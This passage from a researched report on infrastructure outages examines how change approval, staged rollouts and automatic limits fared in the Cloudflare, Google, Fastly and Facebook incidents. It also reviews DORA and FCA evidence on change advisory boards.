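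Cook's comments criticized both sides. Experiments show that warning people about hindsight bias does not remove it, so he called the ideal of an objective postmortem "a fantasy". Investigators also tend to list only the causes they think someone can change, which is why air crash reports do not mention gravity. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* concludes that an investigator's initial model of accidents shapes the results, so a regulator will tend to find broken rules, and engineers who expect design faults will tend to find those.

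### What the latest surveys measure

The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, publishes some of the most detailed figures on human error in outages. In its 2026 survey, 92% of 220 respondents said human error had contributed to their organisation's significant, serious or severe outages over the previous three years. They were split almost evenly between calling it a minor, a moderate and a major contributor. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) also reports that 59% of 199 respondents, who could each choose up to three answers, named staff failing to follow procedures as one of the most common ways human error contributed.

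These figures come from a survey that more than 450 operators and 500 vendors answered in February and March 2026. The answers are anonymous and reflect respondents' own judgement, which may vary with their jobs. Uptime rates the accuracy of its surveys as "fair/good". The outages include power, cooling and network failures as well as faulty software changes, so the survey does not measure how often an approved change goes wrong.

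The 92% is also less decisive than it looks, because people design, install and maintain every part of a data centre, and respondents can trace almost any outage to someone's mistake if they look far enough back. Uptime acknowledges that when a faulty update causes an outage, the fault might lie in the software, the decision to install it or the testing, and that when a generator fails to start, staff usually record a power problem even if poor maintenance caused it. Uptime therefore generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause.

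The figure on procedures has no comparison with days when nothing went wrong, though it appears to favour holding staff to account. Dekker, in a passage that Allspaw quotes, argues that people depart from procedures about as often before safe outcomes as before accidents. If so, finding a departure after an outage explains very little. To test this, researchers would have to count how often staff skip steps on uneventful days. The Amazon employee was following the procedure in any case.

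In a separate Uptime survey from the second quarter of 2025, 87% of the 98 respondents who had experienced an impactful outage in the previous three years said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80% a year earlier. Like the SEC's "could have averted", this was a judgment made in hindsight, by people who already knew how their outages had happened. It suggests that operators see plenty of room for improvement, but it can't show how many of those outages a particular measure, such as an extra approval, would have prevented.

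### Who answers for a design

If the design is at fault, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Amazon apologised as a company and repaired its tool, but it did not identify who had decided that the tool needed no minimum, or who had scheduled splitting the index for later in the year. Customers who lost a morning's business might reasonably feel that blaming "the system" is a convenient excuse.

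But people make design decisions too, generally with more time and information than an operator has, so looking beyond the operator's error can lead to someone with more responsibility for the outcome. British rules introduced in 2016 make that person easier to identify by requiring banks to assign specified responsibilities to named senior managers in advance. The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown* traces these rules to the 2008 financial crisis, after which the government wanted to hold top bankers more accountable. When the PRA found fault with how TSB managed its supplier, it already knew which senior manager was responsible for that work.

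This suggests treating operators who make mistakes differently from people who vouch for a system without evidence. Punishing an operator for an honest slip achieves little, because nobody chooses to make one, and a limit in the tool also protects against the next operator's slip. Vouching for a system without evidence is a choice, so the prospect of a penalty could plausibly deter it. Even then, the penalty has to depend on the quality of the evidence. Knight's executives signed their certifications in good faith, but the signatures provided no information about the router.

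Learning from accidents still conflicts with punishing people for them, because people who expect a penalty have reason to keep quiet. American aviation handles this partly by having the Federal Aviation Administration regulate and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigate. Allspaw pointed out that electronic trading has no equivalent of the board. Johan Bergström, another commenter on his post, doubted that an independent investigator would resolve the conflict. He wrote that outsiders may struggle to tell the story as insiders experienced it, and that official investigations can become a ritual that reassures the public about systems nobody fully controls.

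Fear of blame can also make an incident worse while it is happening. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight and the New York Stock Exchange's 2015 trading halt as examples of "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up something valuable to prevent a larger loss. Someone who disconnects a trading system is responsible for an immediate, visible loss and may never be able to prove that leaving it connected would have been worse. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. Such guidance is more likely to work if staff also know that nobody will punish them for a shutdown that proves unnecessary.

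## Global configuration changes at Cloudflare, Google and Fastly, 2019 to 2021

Google, Cloudflare and Fastly each had a large outage between June 2019 and June 2021 after a change had gone through the company's normal process. At Google, automated maintenance meant for one location switched off network control software in several. Cloudflare and Fastly deliver other companies' websites from servers around the world. At Cloudflare, a security rule that had passed review and testing overloaded processors worldwide. At Fastly, a customer entered a valid setting that triggered a bug in software the company had begun installing 27 days earlier.

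### Why settings go everywhere at once

Cloudflare's servers look up settings for almost every request, for example to find out where a customer's website is. Each server keeps its own copy of these settings because, according to Plouviez in *Introducing Quicksilver*, servers can't wait for a central store to answer over the internet each time, and every data centre has to keep working if it loses contact with the others. A change therefore has to reach every server.

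As at Meta, a slow update can do harm. A firewall rule that is active in only some cities leaves gaps in protection, and if a customer moves a website to a new address, a data centre with the old setting keeps sending visitors to the old one.

A system called Quicksilver updates the copies. Cloudflare's chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming, wrote in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019) that it distributed about 350 changes a second, and that 99% of them reached every machine within 2.29 seconds. Quicksilver numbers its changes so that a server can detect when it has missed one, and gives each database an identifier so that changes can't end up in the wrong one. These precautions get a setting to every server intact, but they don't stop a harmful setting from spreading.

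### An approved rule at Cloudflare

The rule that caused Cloudflare's outage belonged to its web application firewall, which inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. Engineers wanted to improve the firewall's detection of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. The change was ordinary for the firewall team, which had handled 476 change requests for its rules in the previous 60 days, about one every three hours.

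At 13:31 UTC on 2 July 2019 an engineer merged the approved change into the firewall's code. By 13:37 an automated system had built the new rules and tested them on a large collection of harmful and harmless web requests to check that the firewall blocked the right ones. It began releasing the rules at 13:42. The change request included a rollout plan, a rollback plan and a link to the standard procedure, which allowed a firewall rule to go to the whole network at once. Cloudflare released its other software in stages over hours or days.

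The rule was supposed to run in "simulate" mode, which records the requests a rule would block but lets them through. This protects customers from a rule that mistakes legitimate visitors for attackers. But the servers still have to compare each request with the rule, and that comparison overloaded them.

### How one pattern exhausted the processors

The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for. Graham-Cumming reduces the dangerous part to `.*.*=.*`. Each `.*` matches any number of characters, including none, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The second "anything" is redundant, but it gives the software many more combinations to try.

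Cloudflare's software let each wildcard take as much text as it could. If the rest of the pattern then failed to match, the software backtracked, which means that it gave back a character and tried again. Finding a match in the three characters `x=x` takes six attempts:

| Attempt | First wildcard takes | Second wildcard takes | Next character | Is it an equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
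| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes |

Each attempt involves several smaller operations, and Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps in all when one x follows the equals sign. The match takes 33 steps with two x's, 45 with three and 555 with 20. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's. For long texts, doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the work, and 1,000 x's would take about a million steps.

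Text that doesn't match can take more steps, because the software tries every combination before it stops. Twenty x's with no equals sign take 4,067 steps. If the pattern also required a semicolon at the end, `x=x` would take 90 steps, and `x=` followed by 20 x's would take 5,353.

Web requests can contain far more text than this, and Cloudflare's servers were now applying the rule to live traffic worldwide. The processors handling that traffic reached nearly 100% of capacity, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Traffic dropped by 82% at the worst point, according to the account Cloudflare (2019) published the same day.

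In 1968, the computer scientist Ken Thompson had described a way to avoid the problem. His method follows all the possible matches at the same time and reads each character once, so doubling the length of the text only doubles the work.

### What the reviewer could see

A reviewer who knew about backtracking could have spotted the dangerous pattern in the rule, although it sat at the end of an expression more than 100 characters long. After the outage, Cloudflare's engineers inspected all 3,868 of the firewall's managed rules by hand for similar patterns, so the company evidently thought people could recognise the danger once they knew what to look for.

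Some of the danger came from outside the change. Some weeks earlier, an engineer working to reduce the firewall's processor use had accidentally removed a protection that would have helped limit how much processor time a regular expression could use. The tests did not check for excessive processor use, and their logs showed no increase in running time with the new rule. A second reviewer who saw the same passing tests would have had little reason to object. The reviewer could have questioned the immediate worldwide release, but the standard procedure explicitly allowed it.

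Graham-Cumming writes that everything up to the release was done "correctly" (the quotation marks are his). He does not say what the reviewer examined, so his account can't be used to estimate how often another reviewer would have caught the fault.

He lists 11 problems that contributed to the outage, from the regular expression to a status page that staff updated too slowly. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), an outside analysis, treats such factors much as Cook does, as conditions that combined rather than separate mistakes. But a staged rollout would probably have kept websites online, unlike faster updates to the status page. An automated test detected the fault within three minutes, so running the rule for ten minutes on the site that only Cloudflare's employees used would probably have been enough to stop it from spreading further.

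### Twenty-seven minutes

The first alert went out at 13:45, when one of Cloudflare's outside tests of the firewall failed. Many more alerts followed, and engineers at first suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00, they had traced the problem to the firewall using live data from one machine's processors. Two minutes later they proposed a "global terminate", a built-in way to switch off one component worldwide.

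Cloudflare's staff needed another five minutes to switch off the firewall because they logged in to their internal control panel through one of the company's own products, which was down. They had to use a bypass that they had rarely practised, and some of them had lost access because a security feature disabled the credentials of people who seldom used the panel. A team member switched off the firewall at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release.

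Cloudflare's ability to switch the firewall off worldwide at once also helped to end the outage. The planned rollback would have taken longer because it required building the whole firewall twice. Switching the firewall off left customers without its protection until 14:52, though Cloudflare's other defences kept working. In the meantime, engineers moved paying customers' traffic out of one city, then tested their diagnosis and the rollback on part of the traffic that remained there.

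### Maintenance that spread beyond one location at Google

Google's outage happened a month earlier, on Sunday 2 June 2019. Before work on equipment such as power supplies, Google's maintenance software stops the programs on the affected machines or moves them to other machines. Google divides the machines in each location into clusters with separate management software, so that a failure in one cluster does not affect the rest. It spread the programs of its network control plane across several clusters for the same reason.

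Three faults defeated this precaution (Google Cloud, 2019). Google had configured the control programs to stop during maintenance and had marked their clusters as eligible for this relatively rare type of maintenance. Both settings were normally harmless, but a bug also let the maintenance software stop several clusters at once, even in different places. When maintenance began in one location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, the software listed the clusters to stop there. Those clusters also included network control programs in other locations, and the software stopped those too.

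Google had designed its network to keep running for a while without the control plane, but after a few minutes the network lost its routes between some of the affected locations. Treynor Sloss (2019) wrote in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity. Customers' virtual machines in four regions of North and South America became unreachable. About 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had problems with their accounts.

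Google's full report says that engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began, although Treynor Sloss had written the day after the outage that they detected it "within seconds". Diagnosis was slower because the engineers' tools had to share the congested network. Google's backup plans for this included sending engineers to specially protected facilities and giving less urgent traffic a lower priority, but they took time. The engineers found the cause at 1:01 p.m., 76 minutes after the maintenance began, and halted the maintenance software.

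This did not restore the network, because the control programs had lost their configuration data when every copy of them stopped in several locations. Engineers had to rebuild and redistribute the data. Capacity began to return at 3:19 p.m., and full service resumed at 4:10 p.m., four hours and 25 minutes after the start.

Google does not mention anyone approving this maintenance. Treynor Sloss describes the change as "intended for a small number of servers in a single region", and someone who saw only that description would have had no reason to refuse the change. To recognise the danger, they would have needed to know where each program on the list was running. Like Amazon after the S3 outage, Google chose an automatic limit. It said it would make its cluster management software reject any request to stop programs in several locations at once, regardless of who or what had sent it. Google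 kept the maintenance software switched off until suitable safeguards were in place.

Google also planned to store the control plane's configuration in each location, which it expected to make recovery about ten times faster, and to let the network run for longer without the control plane. An incident in July 2025 showed a limit of this kind of protection. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces Google's account, someone disconnected the wrong network switch and split the control plane. The network kept running as designed, but its layout then changed, and its outdated information led to lost data and disrupted services.

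### A valid setting at Fastly

Fastly's outage began at 09:47 UTC on 8 June 2021. Rockwell writes in *Summary of June 8 outage* that on 12 May Fastly had begun installing software with a bug that only a specific customer configuration could trigger, under specific circumstances. A customer then made a valid change that met those conditions, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. Fortune (2021) listed Amazon, Reddit, Spotify, the BBC and the New York Times among the affected websites.

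The customer had used the service as Fastly allowed, so Fortune was misleading when it wrote that the outage appeared to be due to "the actions of a single person". The bug was a latent defect like the one in Knight's order router, but it had been there for weeks rather than years.

Fastly's monitoring detected the disruption within a minute. Engineers took until 10:27 to identify the customer's configuration, which they then disabled. Rockwell writes that 95% of the network was operating normally within 49 minutes, or by about 10:36. But in his timeline, affected services only began to recover at 10:36, and most had recovered by 11:00. The 95% may refer to servers, which can work normally again before every service that depends on them does. Fastly considered the incident under control at 12:35 and began installing a permanent fix at 17:25.

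Disabling the customer's setting stopped the errors at Fastly, but the bug remained for several more hours. Undoing the most recent change can therefore end an outage even if the fault lies elsewhere, provided engineers can find that change. Fastly's engineers found it 39 minutes after the errors were first detected.

Neither change would have looked dangerous to someone reviewing it by itself. The setting was valid, and a staged rollout of the software in May would have revealed the bug only if a customer in an early stage had used the configuration that triggered it. To find the bug beforehand, Fastly would have had to test the software with that configuration, which was one of a very large number that customers could create.

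Fastly promised to find out why its testing had missed the bug and to look for ways to recover faster. In the longer term, it planned to make more use of technology that isolates customers' programs from one another. Isolation is the more promising remedy because one customer's setting would be less able to break everyone else's service, even if it triggered an unforeseen bug.

### Where another approval could have helped

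Each company knew about its outage within about three minutes but took much longer to find the cause.

| | Cloudflare, 2019 | Google, 2019 | Fastly, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What let the change through | A reviewer and automated tests | Maintenance software | The customer's own authority |
| Where the fault lay | In the new rule | In how far the maintenance reached | In software released earlier |
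| First detection | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cause found | 18 minutes | 76 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Recovery | 27 minutes | 4 hours 25 minutes | Most services in 73 minutes |

A more careful review of the change itself would have had a reasonable chance of preventing only one of the three outages, Cloudflare's. At Google, the approver would have had to trace the effects of the maintenance across several locations. At Fastly, an approver would have had to know about a bug that the company had not found.

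A staged rollout would probably have contained Cloudflare's rule, but Google's maintenance was already meant for only one location. In July 2020, a configuration error on a single router in Atlanta cut Cloudflare's traffic by about half for 27 minutes (Cloudflare, 2020). A limited software upgrade had a similarly wide effect in 2013, when it halted options trading.

### How fast a defence has to be

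Cloudflare justifies worldwide release by saying that attackers move quickly too. When someone discloses a weakness in widely used software, others often publish a working demonstration of how to attack it soon afterwards, and customers need protection while they install the fix. Cloudflare had used its fast release process in May 2019 to protect customers against a serious flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Graham-Cumming reports a huge increase in attempts to exploit the flaw soon after it was publicly announced.

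Later flaws support the argument. An exploit for Log4j, a widely used Java program library, became public on 9 December 2021, and Cloudflare's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021) announced three protective rules the next day. In December 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, within hours of its disclosure, according to a security engineer quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Cloudflare's own programme, This Week in NET, said the company had protected its customers worldwide before the public announcement, then saw more than a billion attempts to exploit the flaw in the first 11 days.

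These examples show that a delay of several days would be dangerous, but not that a rule has to reach every server within seconds. If attackers need hours to begin, a first stage of ten minutes takes up little of that time. The delay is more dangerous if attacks are already under way, but even then the company has to weigh ten more minutes of exposure against the chance of taking its customers offline. Cloudflare did not face this choice in 2019, because the rule was not an emergency measure. The company sent out routine rules by the same fast route as urgent ones.

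Cloudflare changed its procedure to release firewall rules in stages, but kept immediate worldwide release for active attacks. It also restored the limit on processor use, planned to add performance measurements to its tests, and began moving to regular-expression software with a guaranteed limit on how long a match can take. The new software protects against a bad pattern even if the author, the reviewer and the tests all miss it.

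According to Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, a new rule now normally only logs matching requests for its first week before it starts to block them. This helps engineers find rules that would block legitimate visitors, but it would not by itself have prevented the 2019 outage, because the rule that caused it wasn't blocking requests either. Emergency rules can skip that week. On 14 October 2026, Cloudflare released one that blocked requests immediately because attackers were already exploiting the flaw it addressed, according to Cloudflare's *Application security Changelog* (2026).

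An urgent rule can start by recording requests instead of blocking them. On 18 November 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced six rules for Java4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used version of Java. The rules only recorded matching requests unless customers chose otherwise. *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by the next day attackers were trying to exploit the flaw while software suppliers were still working on fixes, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

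Graham-Cumming wrote in 2019 that he believed Cloudflare's changes meant "such an outage will never recur". The new procedure covered firewall rules, but Quicksilver still delivered many other settings to the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare identified this rapid delivery as the main thing its two outages in late 2025 had in common.

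## What surveys and regulators found about change approval, 2018 to 2021

Studying outages can't show how often approval works, because a faulty change that reviewers catch doesn't cause an outage. Suppose engineers at two companies each propose 1,000 faulty changes, and reviewers catch 900 at the first company and 100 at the second. Investigators who study the resulting outages will find that someone at each company had approved every change that caused one. The first company will have a ninth as many outages, but investigators can't attribute the difference to its reviewers unless they know how many faulty changes the engineers at each company proposed.

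This selection problem makes approval look less useful than it is. When a reviewer catches a fault, nobody writes a postmortem, and the only trace may be a comment and a corrected line of code. A staged rollout leaves better evidence of its successes because monitoring records the faults it catches, as it did with the bad timeout at Meta.

The 70% in the earlier example was an assumption. To estimate c, the share of faults that approval catches, researchers need data on both the changes that went well and the changes that people stopped. The largest attempts to find out what approval achieves are a series of surveys of people who work in software and a British regulator's review of more than a million changes.

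### The case against outside approval

The best-known finding comes from *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim based on surveys of software organisations. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, they compared four arrangements. In the first, an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, approved every change to live systems. In the second, it approved only high-risk changes. In the third, colleagues reviewed changes, and the fourth had no approval process.

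Organisations that relied on outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered more slowly from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a problem and need a fix, was no different. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to the study notes, organisations with peer review or no approval process performed better, and requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference.

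An earlier survey of more than 9,200 people, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), also described the effect of outside approval on failed changes as negligible. But the change fail rate in that survey did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing. The survey probably could not detect such effects, since it is hard to believe that none of these practices prevents failed changes.

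The fail rate also did not correlate with the survey's other measures, so the researchers left it out of their score for "IT performance". That score combined how often an organisation released changes, how long each change took to deliver and how quickly it recovered from failures. An approval step that adds a week's wait will therefore lower the score even if it catches many faults.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined change approval again, with almost 1,000 respondents. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and those who run it share responsibility for both. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". Low performers made up about 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. They did worse on both speed and failures, so the 2.6 figure doesn't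 show how strongly approval was linked to each.

When DORA tested failure rates separately, it found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It found support for the idea that extra approvals slow releases, which leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these batches fail more.

Small releases fail less often partly because each contains fewer changes. If each change has a 1% chance of being faulty, a release containing ten has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one fault. Releasing the ten separately leaves the number of faults the same, but each release then has only a 1% chance of containing one. Small releases still help, because engineers have fewer changes to search through when something breaks.

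### Why the surveys can't settle the cause

DORA asked respondents to choose a range for their fail rate, and the lowest range was 0% to 15%. An organisation that cut its failures from 10% of changes to 2% would have given the same answer before and after. The answers could show that some organisations were in serious trouble, but not whether approval made a fairly reliable organisation more reliable.

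The sample was not random either, because DORA advertised the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on. It probably reached organisations that already knew about DevOps. Everyone answered at a single point in time, and the analysis relied on correlations.

Outside approval could well cause poor performance, but the reverse is also plausible, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Old systems with many interconnected parts could also lead to both outside approval and poor performance, because they make managers cautious and are hard to change safely. DORA checked whether industry, company size and respondents' experience affected the results, but these only partly indicate how fragile each system was.

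A trial could randomly assign some changes to outside approval, or a company could abolish its approval board in half its departments and compare the results. DORA says it uses surveys partly because companies won't sacrifice profits to provide control groups.

Most firms kept their change approval boards. The Register's column *Love it or hate it, it's time for that Software Power Meeting* (2016) called the survey results "wickedly astonishing" and reported that almost every organisation its author encountered had a board. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* later quoted the passage from *Accelerate* when criticising boards at banks.

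### A million changes at British financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had better data on failures. Its *Implementing Technology Change*, published in February 2021, used figures from 23 banks, insurers and other firms on more than a million changes they had made to live systems in 2019. The firms supplied counts from their own records, so the FCA could distinguish between failure rates that would all have fallen in DORA's best band.

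| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | More than 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | More than 33,000 | 1.5% |

These rates are approximate because the FCA gives the number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, and because each firm decided which changes to call major.

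Major changes usually received the most scrutiny and failed most often. Firms scrutinised them because they were risky, so this pattern doesn't show that scrutiny caused the failures. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the changes' complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller parts. Emergency changes went through faster checks and failed slightly less often than average, but this comparison may understate the value of slower checks. The FCA points out that an emergency change often follows an incident, so staff may record any new trouble under the incident already open rather than as a failure of the change.

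The FCA's data also give a reasonable estimate of the share of outages that follow a change. Firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA in 2019 and attributed 17% to changes. They attributed another 18% to failures at suppliers, about a fifth of which came from the suppliers' own changes. If the two categories don't overlap, changes caused about 21% of the incidents. The share was 20% in an earlier FCA survey covering the year to September 2018, according to The Investment Association (2021).

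Among the 23 firms, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed but 24% of those that the firms rated as high severity. In Google's postmortems the share was 68%, so the share depends heavily on the organisation and on what it counts.

### What a 90% approval rate means

Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes at these firms. They approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions" about how well boards work as a safeguard. The law firm Osborne Clarke described a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

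A careful board can have a high approval rate. If 5% of proposals are faulty, a board that makes no mistakes approves the other 95%. Judging a board requires knowing whether it rejects the faulty ones, which the FCA's figures don't show.

The approval rate alone is not enough to work out what share of faulty changes the boards caught. Suppose boards refused 100 of every 1,000 major changes, slightly more than the FCA found, and 3.8% of the other 900, or about 34, caused incidents. If all 100 refused changes were faulty, the boards caught 100 of 134 faults, or about 75%. If the refused changes were no more likely to be faulty than the rest, the boards caught about four of 38, or 10%. A board that refused nothing may still have insisted on improvements before approving changes.

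Defenders of boards can also reply that staff who expect questions about testing and rollback may repair or withdraw weak proposals before submitting them, so a board could prevent failures without rejecting anything. The FCA's published figures count rejections but not withdrawals, so they can't rule this out. But the same argument could defend a board that approves everything it sees. A firm could test it by choosing half of its proposals at random to skip the board and telling staff in advance. If those changes fail more often than the rest, the board, or the prospect of facing it, has been preventing some failures.

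People's confidence in their change approval process is poor evidence of whether it works. Most board directors who answered the FCA's questionnaire were generally confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major technology changes, but Osborne Clarke suspected that they were too positive about their own work. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) drew on a survey of about 2,400 people. Respondents at companies with the most formal approval rated their change process more highly than other respondents did, yet reported lower rates of successful changes, less frequent releases and longer delivery times.

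Those respondents also said that colleagues often approved changes without proper consideration or bypassed the process without consequences. Asking whether a company has an approval process may therefore reveal little about how much its staff review changes. Puppet and CircleCI also found that companies with heavy formal approval were nine times as likely to have an inefficient process, but they defined efficiency partly as needing only one approval, so this result is partly circular.

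The FCA suggested that many boards act more like "flight control" than a safeguard against bad changes. This can be useful, because a committee that knows about all of a firm's projects can keep their changes from conflicting without judging whether each change is sound. Firms in the FCA's review agreed that dependence on other projects was the most consistent risk factor in high-risk projects. DORA recommends a similar role for boards, which it considers good at telling people about changes but often too far from the work to understand their implications.

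### Which practices went with fewer incidents

In the FCA's review, firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer incidents per change, as did firms that relied less on old technology. These results broadly agree with DORA's, although in both cases frequent releasers look better partly because splitting the same work into more changes lowers the number of incidents per change. Firms that managed risk continuously also did better than those that reviewed it only periodically.

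The FCA's findings on governance were more favourable to formal process than DORA's. It found that firms whose arrangements for overseeing changes were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer ones. Stable oversight may help because staff learn how to use it. DORA similarly found that people who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be among its "elite" performers. But firms may also overhaul their governance after a run of failures, in which case the incidents would have led to the new arrangements.

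The FCA found that firms that described more of their software development as DevOps had a slightly higher rate of failed changes, contrary to what DORA's work would suggest. It drew no firm conclusion because the sample was small. The same caution applies to its other comparisons between firms, since the million changes came from only 23 firms.

### What peer reviewers look for

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by a teammate, backed by automated tests and limits. For example, a program could block a change that would raise computing costs above a set limit, even if a teammate had approved it. But DORA's evidence for peer review is mostly about overall performance, which includes speed, and doesn't show how many faults reviewers catch.

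Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft before AI coding tools existed. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, they interviewed and surveyed developers and managers and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teammates aware of one another's work and produced alternative solutions.

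Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewing depends heavily on understanding the code and the change. A second reviewer of Google's 2019 maintenance would have needed that kind of understanding.

*Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019) reports that almost all teams at Microsoft required a review before a change could enter the shared code, though a few made exceptions, especially for trivial changes. Engineers mostly discussed changes in the review tool, but they often discussed contentious issues elsewhere, such as in person or on a video call, particularly when a problem might reflect badly on someone.

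Researchers who count comments in the tool may therefore miss some of the most serious objections. Even a complete count would leave out the problems that reviewers overlooked. To measure how many faults reviewers catch and how many they miss, a company could add known faults to a sample of proposed changes, count how many the reviewers find, and remove the rest before release.

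## Facebook in 2021 and changes that cut off their own repair

On 4 October 2021 a routine maintenance command accidentally disconnected the data centres of Facebook, the company now called Meta, from one another and from the internet. An automated check should have blocked the command. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable worldwide for about six hours. The outage lasted so long because the command also cut off the engineers who had to repair the damage.

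### A command that disconnected the backbone

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over its backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. When someone opens one of Facebook's apps, its request for data goes to the nearest small facility, then over the backbone to a data centre that holds it. Engineers often take part of the backbone out of service, for example to repair a cable or update a router, a machine that directs traffic.

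Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, wrote the company's engineering account of the outage. During a maintenance job, a command meant to assess the available capacity of Facebook's backbone network took down all of its connections. An audit tool was supposed to stop dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

Facebook did not publish the command or explain the bug. When a reporter for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* asked about the audit tool, a spokesman had nothing to add. A Meta reliability specialist later described the outage to other engineers in a talk whose title offers a clue, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means moving traffic away from it, a sensible precaution before working on one router but disastrous if it happens to all of them.

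Facebook also did not say whether a person or a program issued the command, or whether anyone approved it. A second reviewer who believed the command would only assess capacity would have had little reason to object. Amazon and Google had both added automatic limits after their own outages, but the failure of Facebook's audit tool, the last check on the command, shows that automatic safeguards can fail too.

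Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that all tools have bugs, so actions with such serious consequences need several safeguards. He called Facebook negligent. The charge is hard to judge without knowing what the bug was, but his argument for a second safeguard doesn't depend on that. For example, a check on each router that blocked draining when too few others were carrying traffic could have stopped the command even though the audit tool had failed.

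### How the name servers disappeared

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Facebook ran its own name servers in the smaller facilities, and these servers gave the official answers for its names. Networks use the border gateway protocol, or BGP, to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws its route to an address, other networks can no longer route traffic to it.

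Facebook had set up its name servers to withdraw their own routes if they lost contact with the data centres. This is useful when a single facility has a bad connection, because queries can go to a healthy one instead. On 4 October every facility lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their routes, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

Other networks keep copies of DNS answers, but only for a limited time. Facebook's answers expired after 300 seconds, according to *Facebook Outage of 2021*, a set of university notes, so its names stopped resolving within minutes. The records that tell other networks which name servers to ask lasted two days. Medina (2021) points out in *Facebook Outage Analysis* that if Facebook had moved its DNS to another provider during the outage, some users might have waited two days for the change to reach them. Amazon had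 arranged in advance for two outside companies to host the records for amazon.com.

Working name servers would not have kept the apps running, because the data centres were still disconnected. Medina observed connection errors just before DNS failed and again after it returned, which fits Facebook's account that the backbone failed first. Losing DNS hindered the repair more than it affected the apps, because many of the engineers' tools depended on it.

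### The outage as seen from outside

Several organisations that monitor the internet recorded the outage. Madory at Kentik measured traffic (*Facebook’s historic outage, explained*, 2021), and Davies followed the routes to one of the name servers (*Facebook Down and Out in BGPlay*). Martinho and Strickx at Cloudflare, which runs a public DNS service, tracked whether facebook.com still had an address (*Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*).

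| Time (UTC) | What outside observers saw |
|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook's traffic starts to fall, and it begins withdrawing routes |
| About 15:50 | Cloudflare's service can no longer find facebook.com |
| 15:53:47 | The last route to the name server that Davies followed disappears |
| About 21:00 | Routes start to return |
| 21:20 | Cloudflare's service can find facebook.com again |
| 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook |

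The outage is usually said to have lasted six hours, which is roughly how long it took for Facebook's domain names to work again, but most users waited about seven hours. Facebook did not say when its own first alert came, but outsiders noticed quickly. Cloudflare's engineers opened an incident at 15:51 because they thought their own DNS service might be at fault.

The failure also increased the load on networks unrelated to Facebook. Apps kept retrying and people kept reloading pages, so DNS services received about 30 times as many queries as usual, according to Martinho and Strickx.

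### Why the repair took hours

Engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they normally used to investigate. Their backup route into the equipment was also down, so Facebook sent people to the data centres to diagnose the fault and restart the systems by hand.

Facebook had designed these buildings to be hard to enter and the routers inside to be hard to modify, even with physical access. It took extra time to activate the procedures that let engineers in and allowed them to work on the equipment. They could confirm what was wrong and restore the backbone only after that.

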